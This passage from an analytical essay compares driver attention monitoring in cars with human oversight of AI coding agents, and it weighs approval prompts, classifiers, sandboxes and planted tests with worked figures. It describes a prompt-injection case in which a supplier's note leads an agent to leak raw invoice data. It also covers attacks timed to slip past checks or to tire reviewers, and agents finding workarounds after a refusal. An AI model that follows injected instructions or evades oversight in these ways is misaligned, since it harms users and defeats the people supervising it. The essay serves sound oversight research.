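None of these studies tested a system like those in cars, which would measure whether an agent's user was attending, warn them if not and escalate if they ignored the warning. *Looks Fine to Me* recorded gaze for analysis, not to alert participants during the task. Anthropic's vendor planted a command to measure the testers, but did not compare people who got regular tests of this kind with people who got none. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether a timer, a gaze monitor or a question about the agent's last action would help users catch more errors, or whether users would learn to satisfy it as the Tesla drivers did.

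Auto mode does escalate, but in response to the agent's conduct. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. This brings in a person when something has probably gone wrong, which is better timing than checking in at fixed intervals. But the user may not have looked at the session for an hour, and the rule doesn't give them time to work out what the agent has been doing, which Bainbridge's operators got by coming in early.

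## How far periodic attention checks carry over to agents

A coding agent could check on its user much as a car checks on its driver. Every five minutes, it might ask the user to press a key, and stop working if no answer came. The argument for this is an analogy with cars, and it rests on four premises:

1. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails stop paying attention.
2. Software can detect the lapse from something that is cheap to measure.
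3. A reminder restores people's attention instead of teaching them how to silence it.
4. A person whose attention has returned can prevent the harm.

The evidence from research on drivers is strong for the claim about lapses but much weaker for the claim about reminders. Agents also differ from cars in several ways, most of which make a timer less useful.

### Rare errors and growing trust

A Level 2 car is nearly always right, so its driver stops watching. Until recently, agents made mistakes much more often. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) puts their accuracy on multi-step benchmarks at about 30%. Small errors add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes only 35% of ten-step tasks without a mistake. Someone supervising such an agent finds errors often and has good reason to keep looking.

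The comparison with cars fits better as agents improve. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Users now have fewer errors to find, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

Trust seems to grow too, since experienced users more often let agents act without asking. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also adjusted their supervision to the stakes, the time they had and their interest in the task. Some of this is sensible, because a driver who stops watching the road puts other people at risk, while a programmer who stops watching an agent build a throwaway prototype may be using her time well. Checks at fixed intervals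 would interrupt her as often as someone whose agent was changing a hospital's database.

### What a look at the log reveals

A driver who looks through the windscreen can see the hazard itself, even if she then fails to act, as some of the Volvo drivers did. An agent's log only describes what the agent is doing, often in commands whose effects the user can't see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains.

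Sometimes nothing in the request itself is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. An attacker's instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. She could study the request for a minute and still miss the problem, because it lies in how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

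Gaze is therefore a less reliable sign of attention in an agent's user than in a driver. A better display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of the agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

However, software can record things about an agent's user that a car can't record about its driver, such as whether he opened a changed file before approving it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the supervisor gathers evidence until he has enough to justify stepping in. On that account, the evidence a user looked for matters more than where he was looking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose tracking whether users ask for more information when the stakes rise. Tracking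 these requests comes closer to measuring comprehension than tracking gaze does, though *Looks Fine to Me* found no single behaviour that consistently indicated good or bad supervision.

### Reminders that users learn to answer

Tesla drivers learned within a month to answer reminders by nudging the wheel. Pressing a key would be even easier to learn, and agent users have more ways to avoid the checks. They can switch them off or write a short program that presses the key. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measures of supervision are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once it becomes a target.

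Agents can also have adversaries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers out with requests or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. An attacker who planted instructions for an agent could also tell it to act just after a check, when the user would not expect another for five minutes, whereas road hazards do not depend on when the car last checked its driver.

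### Waiting, several agents and late harm

An agent can usually wait for its user, whereas a car at 110 kilometres an hour can't stop in its lane while the driver works out what is happening. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause if the user does not answer a request for approval. This ability to wait is probably the most important difference, and it is a reason against checking the user's attention on a timer. Carmakers check drivers at intervals because they don't know when a hazard will come, and the car needs help immediately when it does. An agent's software can detect which command the agent is about to run and request approval at that point, so an absent user delays the task but doesn't make it less safe.

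Someone who leaves an agent running overnight may find in the morning that it stopped after three minutes to wait for a reply to a prompt. That gives people a reason to switch prompts off. Some work, such as repairing a website that has gone down, also can't be delayed for long.

One person may also run several agents. A driver who passes an attention check is attending to the only car she is supervising, but a developer with ten agents can pass while reading the output of one and ignoring the other nine. If he divides his attention equally, each agent gets six minutes an hour. More agents also mean more prompts, so running several weakens every kind of check that relies on the user.

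Finally, the harm an agent does may surface long after the action. *Watching Is Not Supervising*, a practitioner's blog post, contrasts a driver, who feels the car drift and corrects it within seconds, with a team whose agent wrote weekly project summaries. The early summaries were good, so the team stopped reading them closely. Six weeks in, the summaries no longer flagged any risks because the documents behind them had changed format or gone out of date, and nobody had noticed. This is only an anecdote, but an attention check during the run would probably not have exposed the fault.

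*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists related problems, including errors that an agent stores and reuses, and external effects that remain after someone restores the files. When errors show up late, users don't get the quick feedback that teaches drivers when to worry. But if an error is reversible and does little damage at first, the user has time for a careful review, which a driver never gets.

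### What a five-minute check would catch

Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of how little a timer can do. All the values in it are illustrative. Suppose an agent takes *r* actions a minute, a fraction *p* of them irreversible, and checks its user's attention every *T* minutes. The expected number of irreversible actions between checks is

*r* *p* *T*.

An agent that takes 10 actions a minute, 1% of them irreversible, takes an average of 0.5 irreversible actions between checks 5 minutes apart. The 1% is close to Anthropic's estimate of 0.8% for agents that other companies build with Claude.

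Now suppose the user's attention lapses for *L* minutes, starting at a random moment. If the user has a probability *q* of passing a check while inattentive, the next check catches the lapse with probability

(1 − *q*) · min(1, *L*/*T*).

For a two-minute lapse and a *q* of 0.9, this is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. The true value of *q* is unknown, but it may well be high, because the Tesla drivers silenced nearly all their reminders and mostly carried on with what they were doing.

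The benefit is even smaller than 4%, because a check that catches a two-minute lapse comes on average halfway through, after half of the unsupervised actions have happened. The timer would therefore prevent only about 2% of the irreversible actions the agent would have taken during such lapses.

More frequent checks would help a little. If they came every minute, two would fall within the lapse, and the chance of catching it would rise to 19% if the user's responses were independent. But the user would face 60 checks an hour instead of 12. A better check, which an inattentive user passed only half the time, would catch 20% of these lapses without extra interruptions.

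If the agent instead asked before each irreversible action, the user would get 6 prompts an hour, half as many as the five-minute timer produces. If it asked before every action, the user would get 600. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 seconds to answer a conventional approval prompt. At that pace, a user would need about 2 hours and 40 minutes to approve one hour of the agent's work.

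The figure of 6 assumes that the software recognises every irreversible action. If it misses a fraction *m* of them and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the other actions, the number of prompts an hour is

60 *r* [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*],

and 60 *r* *p* *m* irreversible actions an hour go ahead without a prompt. For plausible error rates we can borrow from the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, although it looks for actions that overstep the user's instructions, which is a different task. gu-log (2026) relays Anthropic's figures for the classifier's quick first stage and for the full system:

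| Classifier | Missed (*m*) | Wrongly flagged (*f*) | Prompts an hour | Irreversible actions an hour without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 6 | 0 |
| First stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 56 | 0.4 |
| Full system | 17% | 0.4% | 7 | 1.0 |

With the first stage alone, nine in ten prompts would be about actions the user could undo. The full system would produce far fewer prompts but would let an irreversible action through about once an hour.

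The choice depends partly on how quickly users tire. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of prompts, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to 20%. With that number set at 25, the reviewer and the software together let through 57% of dangerous actions when the software asked about every action, but 42% when it asked about only 64% of actions. Both figures are high because Turan chose mostly difficult cases. The benefit of asking less often follows directly from the assumption about fatigue, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers of agents.

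People may also disagree about which actions should trigger a prompt. Turan had an AI model judge 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. It called 87 safe as a pragmatic reviewer and 45 safe as a cautious one. Irreversibility is easier to define than risk, but users could still disagree about whether, say, sending an email to a colleague counts as irreversible.

A well-timed prompt prevents harm only if the user refuses the harmful action. If the classifier misses a share *m* of harmful irreversible actions, and the user refuses a share *h* of those she is asked about, she stops (1 − *m*)*h* of the total. With the full system's 17% miss rate and the 13.6% refusal rate from Anthropic's planted-command test, she would stop 11%. A perfect classifier would raise this only to 14%. If better prompts led her to refuse three quarters of the harmful actions she is asked about, she would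 stop 62% at the same 17% miss rate.

### Asking about the consequence

The closest precedent in cars is Tesla's recall, which made the attention check stricter near traffic lights and stop signs on some roads. An agent's check can be much more specific, because the agent can tell the user what it is about to do and why that matters.

Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs with 80 volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

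| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

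The last design showed the exact wording of the user's original restriction and what the action would do, such as send the auditor an attachment containing data from raw invoice rows. It did not indicate whether the action would break the restriction.

People became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, not just more willing to refuse. With unsafe requests as the signal and refusals as the report, their pooled sensitivity (*d′*) rose from about 1.26 with the short description to 1.77 with the consequence view. Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. After statistical adjustment, the consequence view led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the true difference could plausibly range from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When a violation depended on links across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with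 either design.

Better prompts took about twice as long to answer as the short description, and people rated the workload at 43 out of 100 instead of 27. At 33 seconds each, six prompts an hour would take just over three minutes, which seems manageable. A user with ten agents, each sending six prompts an hour, would spend 33 minutes of every hour answering them. People would probably also miss more harmful requests at work than in this experiment, where half the requests were harmful, because such requests would be much rarer.

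According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has argued for sending reviewers only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. Salerno and colleagues suggest that the prompt also show whether the user could undo the action, and carry a stronger warning when recovery would be difficult.

Scheduled checks can still be useful if they require the user to inspect the agent's work. Zhou and colleagues drew on methods for deciding how often to inspect railway tracks. Their software weighs the time a user spends checking against the time she would lose if she found an early error late and the agent had to redo everything after it. In one example, an agent's five steps succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. A user who has just verified the first step should check again after the second step, after the third, and at the end.

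In an experiment with 48 people and simulated agents, these checks reduced average task time to 229 seconds, from 265 seconds when people checked only at the end. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early but added 4.5% when it came late. The method measures an error only by the time lost, so it would count a permanently deleted file as a few seconds of repeated work. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions add mandatory checks before high-stakes actions.

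### Tallies, planted tests and questions

Some cars can add up a driver's glances away from the road instead of judging each one separately. An agent's software could similarly track how a user reviews its actions over a whole session. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's actions become more complex. Forty two-second approvals in a row on changes to a live system would be more worrying than a single one, which means little because the user may know the command well.

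Nobody seems to have tested whether such a tally predicts missed errors in agents' work. It could also wrongly flag an expert who reads quickly, so the software would need to compare her pace with her own earlier pace.

A tally's usefulness also depends on when it resets. Claude Code's auto mode goes back to manual approval once it has blocked enough actions. According to BestHub's *Claude Code Auto Mode Eliminates Manual Approvals*, a single manual approval then resets the count of blocked actions. The count tracks the agent's conduct instead of the user's attention, but a user who approves without reading can still restore the agent's autonomy with one click. Similarly, a glance lasting a fifth of a second resets the Ford timer.

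Planted tests suit agents better than cars, because an agent's developer can safely show the user a dangerous command that will never run. Mitchell and colleagues propose that users who miss a planted error take a break, change tasks or get more training. Researchers don't yet know whether regular tests would help users catch more real errors, and practice at spotting one rare target does little to help people spot other targets.

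If an agent asks for approval six times an hour and one prompt in 50 is a planted test, a user needs about 167 hours, or just over four working weeks, to complete 20 tests. Twenty tests are too few to judge one person fairly, so they would be more useful for comparing two prompt designs across a large group. Frequent fake errors could also make users distrust the agent, as Bainbridge warned about control rooms.

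Comprehension questions check a supervisor's understanding more directly than a key press does. The nearest precedent is the driving experiment in which the car asked people about the drive. The questions helped bored drivers but not those absorbed in another task. An agent's software could ask the supervisor which folders a command will delete and compare the answer with the command's actual effects. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking broader questions, such as what assumption an approval rests on, and having people record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.

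Hossain and colleagues found that the prompts people understood best also led to the fewest unsafe approvals. But they asked questions to measure comprehension, so we don't know whether asking them would itself reduce unsafe approvals. A user could also paste each question into another AI, or name the right folder without knowing that it holds the only copy of a file. Such questions take time, so they are hard to justify except before the few actions that could do serious damage.

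### Limits on what an agent may do alone

General Motors restricts Super Cruise to roads it has mapped, and developers can similarly restrict where an agent acts alone. They often use a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent's mistakes can't reach anything important. *Human in the Agentic Loop* (Ou, 2026) recommends automating coding but not deployment, and having people review irreversible actions. Amazon caps each agent's privileges and narrows them further for each task, according to *Smaller Batches Sharper Eyes*, a blog post by ppb1701 that also compares agent users with drivers.

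These limits work even if the user has fallen asleep, and they have the best evidence of any of these designs. Hossain and colleagues tested a software gate that blocked an action if the action broke the user's restriction or if the gate lacked the evidence to decide. In 120 simulated attacks on each of two small AI models, the gate reduced the number of runs with an unsafe action from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks with the gate than without it. But when the gate had only partial records of what the agent had done, it blocked so much that only 77% of harmless tasks succeeded.

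Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. Salerno and colleagues add that agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond the task, and that agents look for another way to proceed when a user refuses a request. An agent restricted to one folder can still rewrite the wrong file there.

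Developers could also withdraw an agent's autonomy after its user has a lapse, as carmakers do with lockouts. A locked-out driver simply goes back to driving, but giving an agent less autonomy usually means more prompts, so a user who was already approving without reading would get even more to approve. Developers would do better to narrow what the agent may do, or to pass irreversible decisions to a colleague until the user has rested. There is little evidence for either approach. The month-long Tesla study had only 16 lockouts, and nobody seems to have tested withdrawal with agents. An annoyed user can also switch to a competitor's agent.

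### Surveillance and annoyance

Several of these designs require records of how individuals work. Mitchell and colleagues propose such monitoring, but they describe it as a form of workplace surveillance and warn that employers could use the data to evaluate performance. That would also make the data unreliable, because a programmer who knew that her manager counted fast approvals could wait ten seconds before each click.

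The software could instead respond to a missed test immediately, for example by suggesting a break, and give the employer only totals for the team. The employer could not then identify a reviewer who never reads anything, but that seems acceptable for most office work. Closer monitoring is easier to justify when mistakes endanger strangers, as they do on a road, or when an agent can change patients' records.

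Annoying checks are a safety problem because users can switch them off. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may like systems less when they reduce overreliance. Yet in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 39 of the 48 participants preferred scheduled checks to a single check at the end, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. Most drivers in the 2022 IIHS survey who had received reminders also called them helpful. However, six of the seven tasks that each of Zhou's participants supervised contained an error, so the checks were often useful. People will have less patience with checks if their agent makes only one serious mistake a month.

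### Whether automatic safeguards deserve the effort instead

Some engineers would rather not depend on users' attention at all. Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, argues that human approval of agents fails quickly because people stop paying attention, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. Deoras, of Amazon's cloud business AWS, told Fortune (2026) that the company does not want to overwhelm its agents' users, and recommended sandboxes.

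The measurements mostly support this view. Auto mode caught far more of the planted commands than the human testers did, and Hossain and colleagues' gate prevented most unsafe actions without help from a user. A developer with a month for safety work should probably work on the gate before the attention check.

But automatic safeguards also depend on people, because someone has to state what the agent must not do. Hossain and colleagues' software detected 86% of the violations that built up over several steps, but only 38% when they removed the user's own restriction. Attacks designed to evade the software also lowered detection of these violations, to 75%. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends isolated environments because the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intentions are ambiguous. Automatic safeguards fail in cars too, such as when emergency braking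 did not activate in either of the Ford crashes.

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, and links the site's failures to inaccurate advice that an agent took from an old internal wiki. Amazon then required additional reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Sandboxing an agent limits what it can do but can't stop a person from following its bad advice.

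Hossain and colleagues suggest that the gate handle clear cases and send people only those it can't decide. In their tests with complete records, it would have sent people 8 of 240 cases, 6 of which were violations. A reviewer would have good reason to read such requests carefully. But half of the test cases were violations. If only one action in 1,000 were a violation, and the gate left the same shares of violations and permitted actions undecided as in the tests, only about one in 330 requests would involve a violation. The reviewer would have far fewer requests to read than someone who had to approve every action, but would still be looking for a rare violation.
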